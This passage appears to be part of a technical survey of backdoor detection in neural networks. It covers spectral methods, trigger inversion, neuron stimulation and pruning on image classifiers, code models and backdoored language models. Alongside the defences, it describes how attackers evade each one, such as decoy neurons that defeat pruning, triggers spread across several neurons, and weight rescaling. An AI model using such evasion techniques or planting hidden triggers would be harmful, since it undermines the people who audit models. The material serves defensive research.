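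Hayase and colleagues tested a related attack on networks trained in full. The attacker distorts some real images of deer to make them hard to recognise, and adds a small pattern to their corners. The labels are correct, but the network comes to rely on the pattern. For one kind of distortion, spectral signatures removed all 250 poisoned images and clustering removed 140. When only 125 images were poisoned with the same distortion, spectral signatures removed 1 and clustering removed 17. Correct labels alone therefore don't defeat spectral signatures, but the method again fails when fewer images are poisoned.

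Neither method can separate poisoned examples from clean ones when their activations overlap, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports for subtle triggers such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

### SPECTRE

If ordinary variation hides the poison, the inspector can try to remove the ordinary variation first. This is the idea behind SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues. It rescales the activations so that clean examples vary equally in all directions, an operation called whitening:

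h̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

Here h is an activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the clean examples. In the example above, whitening changes the variance along the ordinary direction from 2s² to 1 and along the poison direction from 1.36s² to 1.36. The poison direction now has the largest variance, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

The inspector doesn't know which examples are clean, so can't compute μ and Σ directly. Using the covariance of the whole class wouldn't work, because whitening would then set the variance to 1 in every direction, including the poison's. SPECTRE instead uses robust estimators, statistical algorithms that recover the mean and covariance of the bulk of the data even when a small share is corrupt. Their guarantee assumes that the clean data are Gaussian and requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the dimension. Hayase and colleagues had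 5,000 clean images per class, far too few for activations with 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first projects the activations onto their top k singular directions.

The last step is to score the whitened activations. Squared length works well if the poison is spread over many directions, and the squared projection onto the top direction works well if it is concentrated in one. SPECTRE interpolates between them with a score adapted from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019):

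τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(C − I)/(‖C‖ − 1))

C is the covariance of all the whitened activations, ‖C‖ is its largest eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With α = 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the directions with the most variance dominate the score. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 throughout. They choose k by trying a range of values and keeping the one that gives the highest average score. The same calculation, run on every class, identified the target class in every experiment with an attack success rate above 33%.

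The table shows attack success rates after applying each defence and retraining. In the two-pixel attack, the attacker puts one pixel on half of the poisoned images and a different pixel on the rest, then uses both at test time. This spreads the poison over more than one direction. The periodic trigger is a set of faint stripes across the whole image.

| Trigger and number of poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Two-means clustering | SPECTRE |
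|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel, 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel, 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels, 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Stripes, 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Stripes, 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in the attacks that left the images correctly labelled. The robust estimate accounts for much of the gain. Of 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed none without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the covariance of the whole class, and 124 with robust whitening.

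These results are very good, but they come from one dataset and from the people who designed the method. They also gave SPECTRE the true number of poisoned images, which it needs to compute the robust estimate and to set how many examples to delete. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) contains a less favourable test. Distillation compresses a training set into a small synthetic one, and the attack plants its backdoor during the compression. SPECTRE caught the poison on some datasets, but on STL10, another photograph dataset, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the experimenters gave it the target class. Hayase and colleagues leave open how well SPECTRE would work against the hidden-trigger attack.

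### Text and code

Activation clustering also works on models that classify text. Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the method found every poisoned review and flagged no clean ones. An inspector could also identify the trigger from a list of the smaller cluster's main words, which began with the signature and included "good" and "fun", words that are unexpected in negative reviews. However, the trigger was a fixed, unique string, and Chen and colleagues call this part of their work an initial exploration.

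Models that write text have no classes to group by, so one option is to treat the whole dataset as a single class. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) runs every example through the model and clusters the activations of its last hidden layer. Using the whole dataset makes the variance problem worse, because the poison is a smaller share of the dataset than of its class. If the poison makes up 0.5% of the examples instead of 5%, the same shift of 6s gives a variance of 1.18s² in the poison direction instead of 2.71s². A whole dataset also has many more sources of ordinary variation than one class does.

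The most detailed test is by Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. Their models summarise a Python function in one sentence, and the payload is a fixed sentence claiming that the function loads safely from disk. They used three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of dead code (code that doesn't affect the result), dead code generated at random from a grammar, and an adaptive trigger that renames variables to suit each function. Without a defence, all three had an attack success rate of 100%, even when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

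Earlier work on code had scored examples along the top ten singular directions rather than one. Le and colleagues compared this default with 28 configurations, varying the number of directions k, the model that supplies the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5, two small transformers trained on code) and the share of data removed. These are the attack success rates after removal and retraining:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Default setting | Best setting |
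|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Random from a grammar | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random from a grammar | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Random from a grammar | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

The best setting beats the default in five of the nine cases, although Le and colleagues count six. They picked the best setting after seeing the attack success rates. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure those rates, so the right-hand column is an upper limit on what tuning could achieve.

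Their most useful finding is that a larger k works better at low poisoning rates. At a rate of 1%, the average attack success rate was 97.8% with three directions or fewer and 10.8% with ten or more. The likely reason, as in the variance example, is that rare poison adds little variance, so its direction comes far down the list and a search of the first few misses it. Le and colleagues also recommend a small k for high poisoning rates, but the evidence for this is weak. At a rate of 10%, the averages were 90.1% and 91.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

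They also question recall, the share of the poison that a method removes, as a measure of success. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned and a filter removes 95% of the poison, about 0.5% of the dataset is still poisoned, which may be enough for the backdoor to survive. The share of the remaining examples that are clean correlated much better with the real outcome (0.76 in rank correlation, against 0.31 for recall). Their "false positive rate" is the share of flagged examples that are clean, which is not the usual definition.

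Le and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Raising k from 10 to 50 cut the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for the grammar trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one, but left it at 100% for the fixed trigger. These rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests a very small test set. For the grammar trigger, the share of clean examples in the remaining data was also the same at both settings to four decimal places, so the improvement may be partly luck.

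A simple search for repeated summaries would also find every poisoned function in this attack, since they all have the same summary. That search would fail if the attacker varied the wording, and reading the flagged functions might not help much either. Le and colleagues cite *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* as finding that people could pick out only 4.45% of the poisoned examples.

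## Reconstructing the trigger of an image classifier

An inspector who has some clean pictures but not the training data can still search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method of Wang and colleagues, does this by looking for a label that the classifier assigns to pictures after abnormally small changes to them.

If a 16-pixel sticker makes the network classify every sign as "speed limit", then the smallest change that produces that label on every sign is at most 16 pixels. A pattern that produces any other label has to outweigh the contents of every picture, which usually takes many more pixels.

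### The search

The search adjusts a mask m, which holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for each pixel. Together they turn a clean picture x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces it, and values in between blend the two. For a candidate label t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

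Σₓ ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

Here f(x′) is the network's output and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives label t a high probability. The second sum adds up the mask values over all pixels, so a solid 4×4 square has a size of 16. Without this penalty, the search could cover each picture with an image of class t. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures are still classified as t. The search can use gradient descent because pixel values can change gradually. Text can't be changed gradually, which is one reason the method fails on text generators.

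The pattern has to work on all the clean pictures, so it can't depend on the details of one. An attacker can often fool a network on a single picture with a change tailored to it, whether or not the network has a backdoor, but such a change rarely works on other pictures. Wang and colleagues took their clean pictures from the training set and got similar results with test pictures. The pictures may not need to show the right classes. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) inspects versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. It runs a search for each label using about 1,000 unlabelled pictures from outside the model's domain.

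### The anomaly index

After one search per label, the inspector has a list of mask sizes and needs to know whether the smallest is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives sizes of 90, 95, 100, 102, 105, 98, 110, 93, 101 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from it are 9, 4, 1, 3, 6, 1, 11, 6, 2 and 79, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 7.41, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the data are normally distributed. A label's anomaly index is its mask size's distance from the median divided by 7.41, so the mask of size 20 has an index of 79/7.41 = 10.7. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. The next smallest mask, at 90, has an index of 1.2, so its label is not flagged.

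The medians matter because the outlier barely changes them. With the mean and standard deviation, the small mask would raise the standard deviation to 24 and lie only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues say that a label with an index above 2 has a probability of over 95% of being an outlier, which is different from the probability that the model has a backdoor. If the sizes of clean masks were normally distributed, about 2.3% of them would fall below the cut-off, so a clean classifier with 43 labels would produce about one false alarm on average. In their experiments, every clean model had an index below 2, so real mask sizes don't seem to follow that distribution closely.

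### How well it recovered known triggers

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They planted four of the backdoors themselves using Gu and colleagues' method, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from researchers who had designed each trigger to excite particular neurons.

| Backdoored model | Labels | Size of true trigger | Size of recovered mask | Clean labels flagged |
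|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

All six had an index above 3, and the method flagged the true target each time. The recovered patterns also worked as triggers, with attack success rates above 97.5%.

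The reconstructed triggers didn't always look like the originals. In the first four models, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the white square, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. In the two Trojan models, it appeared somewhere else and was 6 to 11 times smaller than the true trigger. Wang and colleagues explain that a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and that the size penalty removes any pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

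The recovered patterns activated the same neurons as the true triggers. In the traffic-sign model, the neurons most associated with the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean pictures, 270 with the recovered pattern and 304 with the true trigger. The match was weaker for Trojan Square, where the averages were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1.

Wang and colleagues then used the recovered patterns to repair the models. They stamped the pattern on a fifth of a clean training sample, kept the correct labels and trained for one more pass. The attack success rate of the true trigger fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. This drop doesn't prove that the search found the right trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that similar training with randomly generated images as triggers also brings the rate below 30% when the target is known.

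### Large triggers and several targets

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square used as a trigger on 32×32-pixel traffic signs, and the target label's mask no longer stood out once the square exceeded 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube faces. They attribute the difference to the number of labels, because the masks for clean labels tend to be larger when there are more labels, so a large trigger is still small by comparison.

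*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) gets around this limit by restricting the trigger's effect on the network's activations instead of the number of pixels it covers. Its method, FeatureRE, detected all ten backdoored classifiers whose trigger was faint stripes across the whole image, and wrongly flagged one of ten clean classifiers.

The anomaly index also depends on most labels being clean. Suppose the attacker in the example above had also planted backdoors for the labels with masks of 98, 93 and 101, shrinking those masks to 20. The index would drop from 10.7 to 3.3. If the mask of 90 shrank to 20 too, half the labels would be targets and the index would drop to 0.67. In the experiments, the index became unreliable on traffic signs when more than eight of the 43 labels were targets.

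The search still worked on those models. Every target label had a smaller mask than every clean label, so an inspector who plots the mask sizes may see two groups even though the index flags nothing.

Plotting doesn't help if every label is a target, as in the attack by Gu and colleagues that made a network classify each digit as the next one up. FeatureRE can handle this case because it flags a model if it can find a trigger that stays within fixed limits and succeeds more than 80% of the time, without comparing labels. It flagged nine of ten models backdoored to shift each label to the next, and one of ten clean models.

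A single target can also have several triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one traffic sign, each a small square in a different position, and one run of Neural Cleanse found only one of them. Three rounds of searching and repairing brought all nine below a 5% success rate. An inspector who repairs a model therefore needs to scan it again.

### Triggers that work on one source class

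Searching every pair of source and target labels can reveal a trigger that works on only one source class, and Wang and colleagues found a planted backdoor in a digit classifier this way. But the search is slow when there are many labels. For YouTube faces, their search of single labels took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. At the same speed, searching all 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months.

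K-Arm, the method of Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, reduces the cost by dropping unpromising searches early. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on clean pictures and keep the labels that often score fairly high even when they are wrong. Training on triggered pictures tends to raise the target's score on clean ones too.
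2. Run two short rounds of trigger search for each remaining label or pair.
3. Continue with the search whose mask is small or shrinking fastest, but choose at random 30% of the time, so that a slow starter still gets a chance.
4. Stop when a mask is small enough or time runs out.

On TrojAI models from the second to fourth rounds, the full version of K-Arm classified 89–91% correctly and took three to six minutes per model, compared with over eight hours for Neural Cleanse. A version that needs less computation runs a few steps for every label and then continues only with the smallest masks. It classified only 51–58% correctly, because the true target had the smallest mask in just 60–70% of backdoored models after K-Arm's first two rounds. This rose to about 90% as K-Arm continued.

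These comparisons left out image-filter triggers, which some of the older methods don't support. IARPA's tests on unseen models included them, and K-Arm's AUROC there was 0.90–0.91 in all four rounds.

The speedup is even larger with 1,000 labels. On 14 ImageNet classifiers, half of them backdoored, K-Arm got every one right in under four minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse got 71% right and took about 61 hours each. An attacker can interfere with the first step by training the network to give the target label low scores on clean pictures. In one test, this cut K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 40%, but it also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 80% to 65.5%, which a user might well notice.

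The search is even larger for object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of about 50 hours per object detector, while the contest allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, which narrows the search to promising pairs and boxes, took a few hundred seconds. Its detection accuracy averaged 0.94, compared with 0.61 for adapted image-classifier scanners.

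### Few labels and deep networks

The anomaly index can't detect a backdoor in a classifier with only two labels, such as malignant and benign tumours. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are the same distance from it, and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. The index is also unreliable with three labels. Mask sizes of 90, 99 and 101 are similar, but the smallest has an index of 3.0.

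K-Arm avoids the problem by using a fixed threshold, a mask size of 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet. In the first TrojAI round, where the classifiers had five labels, K-Arm was right 90% of the time and Neural Cleanse 72%, though the methods also differed in other ways. A fixed threshold has to suit the image size, because a mask of size 300 covers 0.6% of a 224×224 image but 29% of a 32×32 one. Shen and colleagues chose their thresholds using 40 labelled models, which someone inspecting a single suspect model usually won't have.

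Network depth is a more worrying problem because Neural Cleanse can fail on deep networks even when the trigger is the kind it was designed to find. Qiu and colleagues tested four large networks, with 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. For each network and dataset, they trained a clean model and a backdoored one, whose trigger was a small white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the picture. Neural Cleanse detected three of the eight backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of the eight clean ones. It judged both models of a pair correctly only for the shallowest network on CIFAR-10.

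One model of each kind is too few to estimate the error rate precisely. But the results show that an inspector should test the method on backdoored and clean networks with the same architecture as the suspect network before trusting a negative result.

### Triggers without a fixed pattern

Because Neural Cleanse pastes one patch onto every picture, it can't reproduce photo filters, triggers that bend the picture slightly (an attack called WaNet), or triggers whose pattern is different for each picture (input-aware triggers).

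FeatureRE replaces the mask and pattern with a small neural network F that can transform the whole picture. It also splits the suspect at its last convolutional layer into a front part A and a back part B. It then looks for a transformation F and a mask m over the activations that minimise

ℓ(t, B((1 − m) · A(x) + m · v))

where v is the average activation of the transformed pictures. If replacing a small share of a clean picture's activations with v is enough to produce the target, those activations probably carry the backdoor. The search also has to keep F(x) close to x, keep m small, and make the masked activations nearly the same for every transformed picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues include this last condition because a working trigger should override whatever else the picture shows.

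They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each trigger:

| Trigger | Caught by K-Arm | Caught by FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Photo filter | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| WaNet | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Input-aware | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

K-Arm raised no false alarms, and FeatureRE flagged one clean model in each test. K-Arm did much worse on input-aware triggers than in the test by its designers, Shen and colleagues, where it caught all eight such models. They had relied on the target's high scores on clean pictures, with an adjusted cut-off, instead of on the mask size. The result may therefore depend heavily on the settings.

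FeatureRE needs about ten clean pictures per class, and its detection accuracy falls sharply with fewer. Attackers can also evade it. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained a backdoored model to mix its responses to the trigger with its ordinary ones, detection accuracy dropped from 98% to 65% (guessing would give 50%). The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean pictures from 94.3% to 87.4%.

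*UNICORN* (2023) takes a similar approach but also learns to convert pictures into another form, in which a filter or distortion, for example, can become a simple mask and pattern. It tested the recovered triggers on pictures that the search had not used. Against WaNet, Neural Cleanse's pattern succeeded 61.9% of the time and UNICORN's trigger 99.95%. For a fixed patch, the rates were 92.4% and 99.6%. These figures come from backdoored models, so they don't show how often the search would find an equally good trigger in a clean model. That matters more for a flexible method, because a network that can redraw the whole picture has many ways to change the label the classifier gives it.

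Searching for the trigger in the activations can also fail. BTI-DBF first uses a mask to separate ordinary features from backdoor features. *BAN* (2024) points out that nothing limits the size of this mask, so its entries can all become ones, in which case it separates nothing. *REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF recovered a patch trigger well, but returned something quite different from the true trigger when the attacker had blended a faint image over the whole picture.

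### Checking a hit

When the search finds a possible trigger pattern, the inspector should first test it on held-out pictures from outside the suspected target class. The 99% success rate during the search applies only to the pictures used to find the pattern, and with few pictures the search can overfit them. Measuring the success rate separately for each source class will also show whether the trigger works on only some of them.

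A success rate near 100% is convincing, but a middling one is hard to interpret. Reese and colleagues report that in object detectors, patches found in clean models can succeed more than 50% of the time, while patches recovered from backdoored models often succeed only 50–70% of the time. The true trigger may also be a filter or distortion that a patch can only approximate. If a clean control model is available, it helps to run the same search on it to see whether it gives an equally small and effective pattern.

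The inspector should also repeat the search from several random starting masks and with different subsets of the clean pictures, because gradient descent can get stuck and a single run may give a misleading ranking. If the same label has an unusually small mask each time, that is much stronger evidence than a single small mask. The pattern's position matters less, since the patterns recovered from the two Trojan models worked well even in the wrong place.

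For a trigger that works on one source class, the inspector can also search for a change that turns the target class back into the source class. If the two classes are similar traffic signs, a small change may turn either into the other even though nobody planted a trigger. A planted backdoor usually makes the change easy in only one direction. Adding this check raised K-Arm's accuracy on the later TrojAI rounds from 75–80% to 89–91%.

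Looking at the reconstructed pattern can help, but a model may still have a backdoor when the pattern looks natural. *Isolate Trigger* notes that some attacks hide the trigger among the ordinary features of the source class, so an imprecise search may return those features instead of the trigger.

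## Testing neurons by stimulation and pruning

An inspector can look for neurons that could carry a backdoor instead of searching for a trigger pattern. A backdoor neuron might have an outsized effect on one output. It might also be idle on clean inputs, because training used spare capacity to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues found backdoor neurons that were idle on clean inputs in their traffic-sign network. But an attacker can also build a backdoor from neurons that are active on clean inputs, so an inspector who looks only for idle neurons will miss some backdoors.

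### Raising one neuron at a time

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, looks for neurons with an outsized effect on one output. Liu, Lee and colleagues expect one neuron or a small group to represent the trigger. When these neurons' activations fall within a certain range, the network predicts the target whatever else the picture shows. ABS pushes a neuron into that range directly, without the trigger:

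1. Run the network on at least one clean picture of each label and record the activations.
2. Choose a neuron and hold the other neurons in its layer at their recorded values.
3. Vary the chosen neuron's activation x and compute the output Zₜ(x) for every label t.
4. For each label t, measure how far the peak of Zₜ rises above the recorded output. Do this for every picture that doesn't show t, and keep the smallest rise, Eₜ.
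5. Score the neuron by the difference between its largest and second-largest Eₜ.
6. After scoring all the neurons, try to construct a trigger for each of the highest-scoring ones.

In a simple example from Liu, Lee and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean picture, and the output for "car" is 0.1. Raising the activation to 70 lifts that output to 1.2, so the network predicts "car".

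The smallest rise matters because a trigger should work on every picture, while an ordinary feature may work on only some. The difference in step 5 filters out neurons that raise several labels. In one CIFAR-10 network, a clean neuron raised labels 0 and 7 by similar amounts, probably because it represented a feature they shared. A backdoor neuron in the same type of network raised only label 0.

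A clean neuron can score highly if it represents something unique to one label, such as the wings of an aeroplane. The trigger search in step 6 is meant to rule out such neurons. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* lists three aims for this search: activate the candidate neuron strongly, change the rest of the layer as little as possible, and keep the trigger small. The search tends to fail on clean neurons because their activations are tied to those of their neighbours, whereas a backdoor neuron can usually change independently. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code tests the ten most likely candidates and flags the model if a constructed trigger succeeds more than 88% of the time.

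### What ABS caught and what it cost

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven architectures and six datasets. With only one picture per label, ABS detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most settings and all of them in many. On CIFAR-10, with triggers covering 6% of the picture, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoored models when it used all 50,000 training pictures and 20% when it used ten. ABS also handles larger triggers and simple photo filters, because these can also produce a strong response in one neuron.

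These results come from the method's own designers, who also scanned 30 downloaded models of unknown status and found suspicious behaviour in at least one. The scan alone can't show whether a planted backdoor or a natural trojan caused it.

Computing the curves exactly took hours on a complex model such as ResNet. In a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, each curve consists of straight segments. Each further layer can add bends, so the number of segments can grow as Nᵏ in a network with k layers of N neurons. ABS therefore samples each curve instead, adding samples wherever three neighbouring points don't lie roughly on a line. It also samples the curves for different labels at slightly different activations, so that a narrow peak missed on one curve may show up as a bend on another.

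The compute needed for sampling is proportional to the number of neurons. For example, sampling 5,000 neurons with ten pictures and 20 activation values would take a million partial runs, each starting from the layer above the stimulated neuron. The trigger searches take additional compute, but ABS runs them only for the few neurons it selects.

### Backdoors that need several neurons

ABS assumes that raising one neuron's activation is enough to produce the target. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) tests this with a backdoor that works only when a picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. Such a backdoor can depend on several neurons being active at once, and it easily evades ABS. Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Stimulating groups of neurons would need little new code, but 5,000 neurons form about 12.5 million pairs and many more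 groups of three or more.

ABS also assumes one trigger per target label. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) lists multiple triggers for the same label as a case it cannot handle. Liu, Lee and colleagues also exclude triggers that work on only one source class from their main claims, although they found that ABS has some potential against them. A negative result is therefore much stronger evidence against a simple backdoor, with one trigger that works on all classes, than against a more complicated one.

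### Pruning idle neurons

Pruning removes neurons instead of stimulating them. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) is based on the idea that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs the network on clean validation pictures and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A "neuron" here is a whole channel, which contains all the outputs of one filter across the picture. The defender then removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

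Pruning has roughly three phases. Removing the first neurons has no effect, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate them. The next neurons respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so removing them lowers the attack success rate while clean accuracy holds. The last phase removes neurons that the clean task needs.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested pruning on three backdoored networks, one each for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The attack success rate dropped sharply after they removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the pruned layer. When they limited the loss of accuracy on clean inputs to four percentage points, the success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, so it is harder to remove completely.

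They then designed an attack to defeat the method. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its idle neurons, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the clean task and the backdoor have to share the remaining neurons. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back as decoys, with lower biases to keep them idle. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor intact. On the face network, the attack success rate fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. On the speech network, reducing the rate to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55 percentage points instead of four.

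### Other ways to choose neurons

An average activation can hide a response to a small trigger. Suppose a channel outputs an 8×8 map, and a sticker produces a value of 10 at one position and zero elsewhere. The map's average is 0.16, but its peak is 10. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2020) found that backdoors shift the peak more than they shift measures that combine the whole map, and that pruning by the peak lowers the attack success rate while keeping accuracy on clean inputs high.

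Adversarial Neuron Pruning, proposed by Wu and Wang in 2021, instead looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weighted input of 4.5 on a clean picture and a bias of −5 outputs zero, because the sum is −0.5. Increasing the weights by 20% and shrinking the bias by 20% gives 5.4 − 4 = 1.4, so the neuron becomes active. If it is strongly connected to the target label, the network may now give that label to clean pictures.

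The method looks for the small changes that do the most damage on clean data, and learns a mask m, with one value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, that limits this damage. It minimises

αL(m · w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ)b)

Here L is the loss on clean pictures, w and b are the weights and biases, and δ and ξ are the small changes over which the maximum is taken. The first term preserves ordinary performance, the second makes the network robust to the changes, and α sets the balance between them. The defender then removes neurons with low mask values. Even before pruning, if the perturbed network assigns most clean pictures to one label, that label is worth checking as a possible target.

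Channel-Lipschitz pruning needs no data. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For a ReLU neuron with weight vector w, that factor is at most the length of w:

|φ(w · x + b) − φ(w · x′ + b)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x − x′‖

For a convolutional channel, the method arranges the filter's weights as a matrix and calculates a similar bound from its largest singular value. It removes channels whose bound is unusually high for their layer, on the theory that a channel that detects a small trigger has to magnify it strongly. If a layer's bounds average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a cut-off of three standard deviations above the mean removes every channel above 1.6.

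A high bound shows only that a channel could magnify some input, not that a trigger exists. The bound also depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. In a plain ReLU network, an attacker can halve a neuron's incoming weights and bias and double its outgoing weights, which halves the neuron's bound without changing the network's output for any input. An inspector who uses the bound as a test needs clean controls and shouldn't rely on it against an attacker who expects it.

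### When a pruning curve is diagnostic

A pruning curve can be evidence of a backdoor if the payload disappears well before clean accuracy falls. To measure the payload, the inspector needs a candidate trigger from trigger inversion, ABS or another search. Clean accuracy alone looks much the same whether or not the removed neurons held a backdoor. As Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg point out, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when pruning has disabled the backdoor.

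Suppose an inspector has found a pattern that sends nearly every picture to one label in each of two classifiers with ten labels, and then prunes the least active neurons. The numbers are invented:

| Neurons removed | Model A: clean accuracy | Model A: pattern succeeds | Model B: clean accuracy | Model B: pattern succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| 40% | 95% | 98% | 95% | 97% |
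| 60% | 94% | 85% | 94% | 96% |
| 70% | 93% | 20% | 92% | 94% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% | 85% | 87% |
| 90% | 62% | 10% | 60% | 63% |

In model A, removing 70% of the neurons lowers clean accuracy by two points and the pattern's success rate by 78 points. The pattern seems to depend on neurons that the clean task barely uses, as a planted trigger might. In model B, clean accuracy and the pattern's success rate fall together. The pattern could be a natural trojan made of ordinary features, but the attacker could also have trained the backdoor to share neurons with the clean task, so this result doesn't rule out a planted backdoor.

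A useful check is to repeat the test on model A with the same number of neurons removed at random. If the pattern fails just as early, it may only be fragile. Testing a clean model with its own best pattern would show whether patterns in clean models also fail early. The inspector should also count how often the pruned network gives the target label to unmarked pictures. A badly damaged network may guess at random or give every picture the same label, which can lower or raise the measured attack success rate for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

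### Pruning experiments on language models

The clearest test on language models, a pruning experiment, gave mixed results. Hughes and colleagues ran it on ToxScreen, their collection of backdoored language models. They expected a backdoor to occupy a small circuit because it comes from narrow fine-tuning, and they expected general ability to be spread across the network. They removed attention heads, feed-forward layers or individual weights, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25. "Sparsity" is the share of heads, layers or weights removed.

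Subtracting the score for guessing, 0.25, changes their results at 50% sparsity. The unpruned score of 0.58 is 0.33 above chance and a score of 0.44 is 0.19 above it, so a model scoring 0.44 keeps 58% of its measurable ability rather than 76%. The last column makes this adjustment, with 0.58 as the unpruned score in every row.

| Payload and parts removed | Attack success rate, before and after | Share of it left | MMLU after pruning | Share of above-chance score left |
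|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests; attention heads | 21% and 10% | 48% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| Answers harmful requests; feed-forward layers | 21% and 7% | 33% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| Answers harmful requests; individual weights | 21% and 2% | 10% | 0.30 | 15% |
| Turns sharply negative; heads or feed-forward layers | 46% and 26% | 57% | 0.44 | 58% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor that suppresses refusals is more localised than general ability. The adjusted figures support this fairly well for pruning feed-forward layers, but only weakly for pruning attention heads. The attack success rate was also low to begin with. Pruning might also damage the model so much that it can't write a competent harmful answer, which would lower the rate even if the backdoor still worked.

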